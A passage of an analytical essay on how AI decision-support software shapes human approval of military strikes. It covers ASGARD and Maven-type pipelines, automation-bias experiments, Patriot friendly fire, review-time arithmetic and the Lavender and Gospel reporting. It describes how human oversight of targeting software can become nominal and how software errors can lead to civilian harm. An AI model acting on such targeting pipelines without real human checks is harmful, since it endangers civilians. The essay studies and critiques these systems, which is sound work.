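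A Palantir representative gave Janes the example of a message sent to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a tactical data network for military aircraft. The pilot would only have to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot can therefore stop the strike, but is mainly deciding whether to fire at that moment. A pilot with a good camera and a few spare minutes may be able to check what the target is, but one firing from beyond visual range relies on the people and software that chose it. Janes's account does not make clear whether the example came from combat, a trial or a demonstration.

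Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the system is adaptable "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* notes that Palantir has also repeatedly said that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. A client could automate everything except one approval and still have a human in the loop, so Palantir's assurance is little guide to how many of the four decisions a person makes in a given force.

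Automatic transfer also makes it harder to take an approval back. In the invented case, the officer approves the rocket battery at 14:00, and the rockets will land at 14:08. At 14:03 the analyst finds that the vehicle is a truck and corrects the entry. Her correction updates the shared map, but it stops the rockets only if it also reaches the battery before launch. For that to happen, the connection has to carry cancellations as reliably as orders, or someone has to radio the battery.

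### Britain's ASGARD

The British Army's targeting network, ASGARD, spreads the work across programs from several companies. The army launched the project in October 2024 and tested the network in Estonia the following May. Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD* (2025) describes how a target passes through it:

1. Altra, software from the German company Helsing, identifies a target in drone video and produces a message in a format that the other programs can read.
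2. Lattice, a network program from the American company Anduril, passes the message on.
3. The commander uses Sitaware, a command program with a shared picture of the battle, to decide what to target and how.
4. PRIISM, a program from Research Innovations, handles the legal review, the collateral damage estimate and the choice of weapon.
5. A call for fire goes to the artillery or to Helsing's HX-2 strike drone.

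In this order, the commander decides before the lawyers have finished and before anyone has estimated the harm. Rozouvan, in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*, gives a different sequence: sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect. Both accounts can be right if the commander picks a target first and someone approves the finished plan later. But if the commander's choice in Sitaware is the only human decision, the legal review comes too late to inform it. A lawyer with doubts then has to get a superior's decision reversed, which is harder than advising against it beforehand.

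It is also unclear what a legal review in PRIISM involves. Calibre Defence calls the program a digital version of a headquarters cell that coordinates ground and air forces. That suggests specialists doing their usual jobs on a shared screen instead of talking to one another, but it would also fit software that checks a target against stored rules and leaves the lawyer to deal with exceptions.

ASGARD currently has a human in the loop. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, quotes a report in The i Paper that the system can technically run without human oversight. The group's *Killing By Code* says insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop software for the "decide" stage under a four-year agreement.

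The network is also gaining sensors. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports that ground robots from ARX Robotics identified targets during an exercise in Kenya and sent them to ASGARD. The company says this made the process ten times faster. With more sensors, the same officers and lawyers have more targets to approve.

ASGARD will form part of the Digital Targeting Web, a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the British forces. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the web as decision support for human "deciders". Tollast and colleagues criticise a principle on safeguards that the web's developers have adopted. The UK Defence Journal reports their argument that legal and ethical checks cannot speed up a targeting cycle, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object. If they are right, designers who want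 both speed and checks have to decide how much delay to accept for each check.

ASGARD depends on its radio links, and Calibre Defence points out that Russian forces are good at jamming such links. Commanders therefore need to decide in advance what happens if the link to the lawyer or the commander fails when a target is ready for approval. Either the strike waits, or the authority to approve it passes to someone nearer the front, who may have less information.

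### What a log can show about deliberation

After a mistaken strike, investigators will want to know whether anyone considered it carefully before approving it. A log can show the order of events. If the officer approved the strike at 14:00 and the legal field changed to "complete" at 14:05, the review was either done late or recorded late, and investigators know whom to question. A log can also contradict an officer's account. An officer who opened and approved 40 targets in two minutes did not read all 40 files in that time, though he may have studied them earlier on paper.

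The time between opening a file and approving a strike is limited evidence of how carefully an officer reviewed it, and a long interval proves less than a short one. Two officers might each open the launcher's file at 13:56 and approve the strike at 14:00. One compares the image with the intercept and telephones the analyst, while the other spends the four minutes on a call about fuel deliveries, yet their log entries are identical. A short interval can also mislead, because an officer who approves after five seconds may already have spent an hour discussing the strike, which the software did not record.

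Builders can collect better evidence of review by recording which documents the officer opened, or by requiring a written reason for each approval. But an officer can open an image without looking at it, and people who have to justify dozens of approvals in a shift will probably start pasting in the same sentence. Experiments are therefore a better way than logs to measure how carefully people review what the software gives them.

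When a decision involves several programs, no single log covers all of it. For ASGARD, investigators might have to combine records from Altra, Lattice, Sitaware, PRIISM and the artillery's fire-control software. If two of the programs' clocks differ by a minute, the combined record could show a lawyer objecting after an order was given, when the objection actually came first.

A log of changes also misses a decision to leave a target unchanged. Target Workbench's "Activities" tab lists changes to a target, such as a move to another column. An officer who studies the vehicle for ten minutes, doubts that it is a launcher and leaves it where it is may add nothing to the list. The next officer on shift finds a target that still seems to be waiting for approval. A "wait" button with a field for the reason would record the first officer's doubts.

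## How machine outputs shape the human choice

Armed forces promise that a person makes the final decision to strike. One could test whether that decision is independent of the software's earlier work by changing only the software's output. Suppose an officer is deciding whether to strike a vehicle under trees, and the software labels it "truck" instead of "launcher". If the officer would approve the strike with one label and refuse it with the other, the decision depends on the software's output.

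If a human choice is separate only when the software does not influence it, no useful decision-support system leaves the choice separate, because a system that never changed a decision would not be worth buying. It matters more whether officers follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Experiments have measured both, but most of the participants were not people who plan military strikes.

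### Four routes of influence

The first route is selection, which covers both what the software shows and how it describes it. In the invented launcher search, the detector flagged 67 of 1,000 vehicles and missed 2 of the 20 launchers. An officer who reviews only the 67 flagged vehicles can rule out trucks but cannot find the 2 missed launchers. Researchers call this an error of omission, in which people miss something the aid did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). In an error of commission, they follow the aid's wrong advice.

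When the software selects what to show an officer, it also selects one wording and leaves out others. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that such framing can undermine careful judgement. The same vehicle could be described as "79% likely to be a launcher" or "21% likely to be a civilian truck", but the second description would probably make more officers pause.

The second route is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. An officer who sees the rocket battery at the top of the menu starts from there and looks for reasons to change. The effect is much the same whatever the source of the anchor, even if it is the officer's own first impression.

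In the third route, automation bias, the source does matter, because people check less when they think a machine has done the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if a correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Command software can easily make rejecting a suggestion harder than accepting it, for example by requiring one click to approve a target but a written reason to reject it.

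The fourth route is the slower loss of the skill or habit of checking. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that tools which reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over their judgement. Accurate software may make this worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who reviews 50 nominations a day sees ten wrong ones if 20% are wrong, but if only 1% are wrong, she sees one every two days on average and gets little practice at rejecting them.

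### Experiments on a military task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, after they answered, a human analyst or an AI algorithm recommended an answer, and they could change theirs. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

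In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

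The curve measures how much people relied on AI, not how often this led them to a wrong answer, because some of those who switched were correcting a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 right answers out of 5 during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to rely on a well-tested algorithm.

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis below covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against a guide.

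| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful for judging a reviewer because it gives the chance that a wrong recommendation gets through. Cadets let through about one in twelve wrong recommendations, and the public nearly one in five. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public.

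Kahn and colleagues conclude from the third row that people rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. This is doubtful because their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 rounds, and the analysis counts 516. Cadets who kept an answer the AI agreed with were not rejecting its advice. The same problem would make the rates in the first two rows too low, since cadets who had already made the AI's mistake could not switch to it.

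The evidence for a gap between cadets and the public is stronger, but the cause of the gap is uncertain. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and the researchers think this training may have helped. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%, and they took the survey three years later. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. However, no one assigned some cadets to training and others to none, so the comparison can't establish whether training caused the gap.

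Participants in both experiments answered before they saw the advice, which acted as a safeguard. MSS users see a yellow box around the object from the start, so staff may follow wrong labels more often than the cadets did. The cadets' survey also took a median of 12 minutes, too short for a habit of checking to fade, and did not test errors of omission.

### Officers, pathologists and the rejection of good advice

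Senior officers say they are cautious about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer rated nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology used in a large war. The descriptions differed in features such as the technology's precision, human control and the civilian deaths it caused. On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), average trust was 0.68 when people shared control with the AI and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It was 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest.

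These ratings suggest that officers do not trust every machine they are given, but they do not measure automation bias, because no officer had to accept or reject a particular recommendation. An officer who reports distrusting autonomous weapons in a survey may still approve a target nomination without opening the file after reviewing dozens of others on a night shift.

Medicine offers more evidence about experts doing their own jobs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists did better overall with AI, and automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent. It may have pulled the pathologists further towards the AI's wrong answers, but there were too few cases to be sure.

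The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that showed no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of the public may therefore overstate the bias among professional analysts, at least when their workload is light. According to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip checks under heavy mental load, so the bias is likely to be stronger in war.

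The pathologists were also reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not it was right, and in combat such reluctance can be fatal. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In the launcher search, an officer convinced she had found a launcher could make the same mistake if the software correctly relabelled it a "truck". Teaching staff to distrust software would make that mistake more likely.

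### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The opposite error is the usual explanation for two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq 15 years later. During the 2003 invasion, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

The missile attacks that the Patriot batteries were meant to detect were rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine ballistic missile attacks that the Patriots might have had to counter in the first 30 days of combat, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. About a third of the alarms an operator faced would then have been false,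 even though the system could have seemed nearly perfect in tests.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, blamed training. He wrote that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Horowitz and Kahn describe a wider set of failures, in which the tracking and identification systems went wrong and established practice favoured the automated settings. The second shootdown came after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control, so formal authority to stop a launch was evidently not enough to prevent it.

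CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that doctrine, training and certification affect how far people depend on it. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) examines an earlier stage, when the military buys and develops software. In one earlier Patriot failure, the computer lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the system for so long without restarting it.

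These explanations are compatible, and the case is less direct evidence of automation bias than people often suggest. A crew that follows procedure, believes its training and has seconds to act may fire at a friendly aircraft without unusual psychological weakness. But such a crew is not a reliable check on the machine's errors.

### Wrong approvals among 100 nominations

The value of a human check depends on how many wrong nominations the reviewer rejects. In the launcher search, a flagged vehicle had a 79% chance of being a launcher after the radio intercept. Suppose a headquarters nominates 100 such vehicles, of which 79 are launchers and 21 are trucks. The reviewer approves 95% of the launchers and rejects a share r of the trucks. The share of approvals that are wrong is

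21 × (1 − r) / [79 × 0.95 + 21 × (1 − r)]

| Review (invented numbers) | Launchers approved | Trucks approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 21 | 21% |
| Rejects 80% of trucks | 75.05 | 4.2 | 5.3% |
| Rejects 30% of trucks | 75.05 | 14.7 | 16.4% |

A careful reviewer removes most of the machine's errors. A less careful one also reviews 100 files but approves three and a half times as many trucks wrongly flagged as targets. Both headquarters have a human in the loop, and the less careful one would look more productive because it approves about 90 targets instead of 79.

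A better detector can make up for a worse reviewer. If 99 of 100 nominations are right and the reviewer rejects only 30% of the wrong ones, 0.7% of approvals are wrong, a far smaller share than for the careful reviewer above. But suppose snow or decoys reduce the detector's correct nominations to 79 out of 100. If the reviewer has grown used to a nearly perfect detector and still rejects only 30% of the wrong nominations, 16.4% of approvals are wrong.

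### When reviewer and machine use the same evidence

A reviewer's rejection rate can fall to 30% without laziness. Suppose that 14 of the 21 trucks carry long pipes and look like launchers to anyone viewing the image, while the other 7 confused only the detector. The reviewer looks at the same image and rejects 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. That is 1.4 plus 4.9 trucks, or 6.3 of 21, which is 30%.

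More time with the image, or a second reviewer using the same image, would do little to help identify the 14 trucks with pipes. If a colleague with the same abilities checks the approved files against that image, the share of approvals that are wrong falls only from 16.4% to 14.4%. If she instead uses a different sensor and rejects 80% of the remaining trucks, regardless of their appearance, the share falls to 4.0%. In both cases she also wrongly rejects another 5% of the launchers.

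Multiplying the error rates of the machine and the reviewer gives the chance that both are wrong only if their errors are independent. Two signatures on a file are weak evidence of independence, because both people may have relied on the same picture. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, a commentary on the school strike in Minab, people were in the loop but no one checked the old data against the latest satellite feeds.

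### Chains of models

In July 2026 Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story about errors that pass from one model to the next. In the story, a fictional army is watching a disused community centre when a phone enters the area and sends a message. Software translates part of the message as "launching soon". The analyst cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

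The translation triggers an emergency procedure. Software links the phone to a man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, based on data such as his online contacts, phone calls and movements. The system classes anyone who scores seven or more as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the result. A drone's computer vision then finds people loading boxes into trucks and labels them military-aged males. The analyst urgently recommends a strike.

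The story is most persuasive in showing how the first doubtful output affects the checks that follow. The words "launching soon" strengthen the case against Christo and leave less time to examine it. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that such models "build off of each other". She considers the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because people under pressure simply approve what the AI recommends.

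The story is fiction, so it can illustrate how errors compound but not how often they do. If each of five models is right 90% of the time, and each needs the previous answer to be right, all five are right only 59% of the time. But more models can also reduce errors if later ones check the earlier answer instead of relying on it. If two independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of harmless trucks, both will wrongly flag the same truck only 0.25% of the time. Christo's score is a weak check because its inputs overlap. A civilian with a cousin at the nearby base might well have the contacts, the calls and the journeys.

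Scoring a person from calls and posts, the story's central step, is also a different task from recognising a vehicle. Wood and colleagues caution that criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another.

Supporters of decision-support software argue that a good system makes checking easier. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect it to speed up ammunition resupply and air tasking while maintaining quality and human judgement. The tools they describe do not yet exist, but the mechanism is plausible. An officer who can open an intercept next to an image is more likely to compare them than one who has to telephone another office. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* is consistent with this, finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

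One of Khlaaf's examples can support either side. She cites an Associated Press investigation that found an Israeli system had confused an Arabic word for "payment" with "payload" and put people on a target list before someone caught the mistake. Christo's analyst could also see the original message but not read it, so a link to the source would have helped only if the translator had been on duty.

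### Remedies and the evidence for them

Showing users the uncertainty in AI advice has had mixed results. Cadets relied more on advice from a well-tested source, which suggests that trained users can respond to information about reliability. Explanations are less dependable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Fluent text can also make wrong advice more convincing.

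A wrong estimate of uncertainty may be worse than none. If a detector is usually wrong in snow but still shows 0.9 confidence there, it gives a conscientious officer a reason to approve what it flags. A more useful screen might show how often the detector's flags were right in the same area and weather during the past week, if anyone has checked enough of them to know.

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's can reduce over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But the order may matter less in some tasks. In a 2026 randomised trial of doctors, summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

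The method also takes time, and it may make people cling to their first answer. Suppose it raises the share of trucks rejected from 30% to 80% but lowers the share of launchers approved from 95% to 80%. In the invented case, the number of approved trucks falls from 14.7 to 4.2, and approved launchers from 75 to 63. A commander might accept that trade-off near a town, but not when the launchers are about to fire on a town.

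A headquarters could not ask analysts for a blind judgement on every detection, but it could ask for one on every nomination, because there are far fewer of them. The analyst would see the image without the yellow box, write down what the vehicle is and then see the software's label. If the two answers differed, the file would go to someone with another source of information. This combines the method with independent second review, which is supported mainly by the arithmetic above. Second review is less useful if the second reviewer already knows the first one's answer.

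The cadet results give some support to training, but the Patriot record is a reason not to rely on it. CSET finds that organisational efforts against automation bias can succeed, but that accidents remain possible. Its separate study of pilots found that even highly trained users are vulnerable to confusing interfaces. Training also has to address both following bad advice and rejecting good advice, because the cadets followed bad advice less often but were not clearly better at accepting good advice. Practice on a mix of right and wrong recommendations, with prompt feedback, would address both errors better than a lecture about automation bias.

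*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that design largely fixes the conditions for real oversight before a system reaches its users, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The argument is right about a detector's training data or a missing source link, but less convincing for software like MSS, whose users keep changing their displays and workflows. For example, a headquarters that adds a one-click approval button after certification changes the conditions for oversight.

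Regular tests in each headquarters would catch such changes. During an exercise, where no order can reach a weapon, staff could plant files of known trucks among the nominations and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 16 of 20, the estimated rejection rate is 80%, but with so few files the true rate could be between about 56% and 94%. Staff would need several hundred planted files to reliably distinguish a reviewer who rejects 80% from one who rejects 85%, but 20 are usually enough to expose a reviewer who rejects only 30%.

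## What the division of work does to speed

Command software speeds up the work before a human review much more than the review itself, so files reach the reviewer faster. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the planted trucks in an exercise may reject a smaller share when files arrive twice as fast.

### Faster preparation, the same review

Suppose, again using invented numbers, the staff in the launcher search needs 110 minutes to prepare a target for approval, including finding the vehicle, collecting the reports on it and matching a weapon to it. An officer then reviews the file for 10 minutes, which is 8% of the 120-minute total. If software makes preparation 20 times faster, it takes 5.5 minutes and the total falls to 15.5. The review still takes 10 minutes, which is now 65% of the total.

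Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p = 110/120 and s = 20, the answer is 7.7. Even instant preparation would make the process only 12 times faster. A commander who wants more speed will therefore look at the review. Doubling the speed of preparation again would save less than three minutes, while halving the review would save five.

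The pressure is greater when there are many targets. Before the software was introduced, one team finished a file every 110 minutes, so a single reviewer could keep up with 11 teams. With the software, one team finishes about 11 files an hour, but the reviewer can check only six. After a 12-hour shift, 59 files are waiting for review. The headquarters can add reviewers, nominate fewer targets, let some of them wait, or cut the review from ten minutes to five and a half. Only the shorter review requires no extra people and no dropped or delayed targets.

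Speed matters more when the target can move. If the launcher drives off 30 minutes after the first detection, the old process is too slow to hit it. With the software, the rocket battery, which needs 8 minutes, hits the launcher 23.5 minutes after detection. The aircraft has a better chance of destroying it but needs 22 minutes, so it would arrive in time only if the officer cut the review to 2.5 minutes. For a bridge or a barracks, ten more minutes of review usually make no difference.

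### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises. CSET reported in 2024 that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using MSS and a cell of roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. In their 2026 paper, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco restated the comparison as a 20-person team doing what "had required a team of 2,000".

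The 2003 cell had only 25 people, according to Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the war. The 2,000 were probably the staff of the whole air operations centre around it, though CSET does not identify them. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary, lists 1,966 people at the centre on 21 March 2003. Their work covered an air campaign of more than 41,000 sorties in 30 days, including transport and refuelling flights. Missions against time-sensitive and other dynamic targets, the kind the cell worked on, numbered 842, or about 28 a day.

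The corps's cell had 20 people, against 25 in the cell it is compared with. A comparison of everyone involved would also have to count the people elsewhere who supplied the corps with imagery, detection models and software support, and that total is not public. The corps was also running an exercise, and mainly planning artillery fire, which needs no aircrews, escorts or refuelling tankers. These figures do not establish a hundredfold saving, though MSS may well have saved a great deal of staff work.

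Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the development of MSS at the corps, has given a lower figure. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reports his account of a classified study, which found that planning a campaign as large as the Iraq war took a tenth as many people with the system. He thought the saving had grown since.

The 2003 cell was also quick. Its command and control director told Orban that it had got support to special forces teams within two to three minutes. The number of targets a small staff can handle has probably changed more than speed has. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting the targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. If all 20 people in a cell worked separately and spent the whole hour making decisions, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each one.

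### Eight or nine systems

CSIS quotes Stanley's claim that MSS merged eight or nine systems into one. The merger saves the time people spent copying a detection from one system to the next and removes copying errors, but Stanley did not say how long the copying took. The officer must still decide whether the vehicle is a launcher, though the merger may make the evidence easier to reach.

CSIS reports that an NGA official, quoted anonymously in Katrina Manson's history of Maven, credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and LLMs with a further fivefold increase. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's figures as about 1,000 targets a day before LLMs and 5,000 with them. These figures measure how many targets the system can process, not how many a person can review or how many the available aircraft and missiles can hit.

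### The first 24 hours in Iran

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before MSS but gives no earlier figure, and the record from 2003 suggests a smaller increase. By the US Air Force's count, the coalition struck about 19,900 aim points in Iraq in 30 days that year, or roughly 660 a day. The two figures are not equivalent, because one target can contain several aim points, and most of the 2003 strikes supported ground troops or hit whatever pilots found in an assigned area. Even so, a force with enough aircraft could evidently hit hundreds of aim points a day without AI software.

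Many of the 1,000 targets were on a list before the war began. Lopez reports in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* that Caine spoke of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets. Caine also said that precision weapons had neutralised "hundreds of preplanned targets". The exact share of the 1,000 that was preplanned is not public. According to The Economist, the intelligence staff at Central Command produces a database of thousands of possible targets, and Israeli planners arrived with thousands of their own, whose munitions they had already worked out.

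Central Command counted more than 1,250 targets struck in the first two days of Operation Epic Fury (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*) and more than 5,000 after ten days (Mobility Engineering Technology, *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*). After 38 days the total was over 13,000.

| Period | Additional targets, approximately | Average per day |
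|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | 250 | 250 |
| Days 3 to 10 | 3,750 | 470 |
| Days 11 to 38 | 8,000 | 290 |

Each total is a minimum, so the differences between them are approximate. The drop on the second day is consistent with the force opening with a prepared target list, although a large first salvo of missiles could also explain it. The totals may have recovered afterwards because staffs found new targets quickly, or because aircraft worked through the rest of the old list once Iran's air defences were weaker.

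LatestLY reported that Caine put the number of dynamic targets for the whole campaign at more than 4,000. That is about 31% of the total, and the share was probably lower on the first day because the prepared list was still full. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that many targets were probably on the move and that some may have been dynamic. She says the LLMs sped up the processes that allow a quick decision and did not find targets by computer vision.

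The first-day total is therefore a poor measure of how fast a staff can get from a detection to a strike. It reflects months of preparation and a very large force. MSS may have saved staffs the most time before the war, while they were building the files.

### Review time at different strike rates

Suppose a headquarters has ten people with the authority to approve targets, and each works 12 hours a day on nothing else. Together they have 7,200 minutes a day, so if they approve 1,000 targets, each target gets an average of 7.2 minutes. The staffing is hypothetical, but the daily rates in the table are reported. Three come from a European general who told The Economist, "We are moving from ten targets a day to 300", and said the aspiration was 3,000.

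| Targets a day | Where the rate comes from | Review time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The general's old rate | 12 hours |
| 300 | The general's new rate | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | US strikes on the first day in Iran | 7.2 minutes |
| 3,000 | The general's aspiration | 2.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | Reported capacity of MSS with LLMs | 1.4 minutes |

Approving targets in advance leaves much more time to review the rest. If commanders had approved 700 of the 1,000 targets before the war, the ten approvers could spend an average of 24 minutes on each of the other 300. If the approvers also spent two minutes checking each of the 700 for changes, that average would fall to about 19 minutes. Nobody outside the military can calculate the real figure, because neither the number of approvers nor the share of targets approved early is public.

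An average also hides bursts of activity. If twelve launchers appear within the same ten minutes, they do not get 24 minutes each, even if the rest of the afternoon is quiet.

### Gospel and Lavender

The most specific public claims about review time concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new targeting system produced 100 a day. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military used up its prepared targets within days of the war's start in October 2023, then turned to Gospel for hundreds more.

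In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked. The main check was that the target was a man. According to the investigation, the military approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found about 10% were wrong. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. If the same error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

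What the officer checked in those 20 seconds matters more than how long the check took. Checking that the target is a man can catch a woman who is using a marked man's phone, but even three minutes of the same check would not catch a male relative or a policeman whose pattern of calls resembles a militant's.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. Both sides describe analysts who consult a computerised list of people, but they disagree about whether software predicted who belonged on it and how much checking followed.

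Later reporting has not settled whether 20 seconds was a typical review time. In 2026 The Economist reported that people approve each target in both the American and Israeli forces, except in extreme circumstances such as air defence against many incoming missiles. That approval could follow a long review or a very short one. The same European general thought Israel gave its decision-support systems more autonomy to generate targets than he would have been allowed to give them.

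Since 2024 it has also become clearer that information about targets can go out of date before a strike. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes killed civilians, staff reviewed their information and often found that Hamas had once used the building but had moved out, and families had moved in. The military rechecked its targets from time to time, but not often enough. A large target bank makes frequent rechecking harder. If a bank holds 6,000 targets and a proper recheck takes 30 minutes (both figures are invented), checking every target once takes 3,000 hours, or nearly 19 eight-hour days for 20 analysts. Software that adds targets faster increases that work unless it also speeds up rechecking.

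### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

In air planning, finding information takes up much of the time. The 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes dates from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to speed up the stages from target development to the finished order. These stages add up to 60 hours but overlap by 12, so they occupy 48 hours of the cycle. The commander's guidance takes another 12 hours, and the last 12 fall between the order and the first flights. Even if planning were instant, the cycle would still take about 24 hours unless commanders shortened those two parts as well.

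Their example of the data problem involves a target that needs four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles. Pilots need a specific qualification to use this missile, and only the squadron's files record who has it, so somebody has to call the squadron and ask. The decision is easy once the answer arrives, but a better optimiser would not make the answer arrive sooner.

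Similar questions come up about ships' working launch tubes and aircraft fuel tanks. The people who have the answers are often reluctant to share their files because others may misread them or find errors. Staff at almost every command the two researchers visited or spoke with joked that Microsoft Office was their primary weapon system.

Some of the delay does come from calculation. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission, which then changes the refuelling, the escorts and other missions. People can rarely work through those changes in time. An older Air Force study implies that allocating aircraft now takes 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could draft the allocation in minutes, and that review and revision might then take a few hours. They do not expect software to choose weapons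 or plan the details of individual missions reliably, so experienced people would still do that.

This is a proposal, and nobody has measured how the 72 hours divide between searching, calculating and judging. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote in March 2026 that AI could turn processes that took hours "and sometimes even days into seconds". He may be right about some processes, but in the same month The Economist described air tasking orders as still typically covering operations two days ahead.

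### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of faster software argue that slow staffs miss fleeting targets, and that software gives people more time to think by freeing them from copying and searching. These arguments can conflict, because time saved to act sooner cannot also be spent thinking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in ammunition planning, staffs could use the saved time to respond faster or to examine plans and alternatives for longer.

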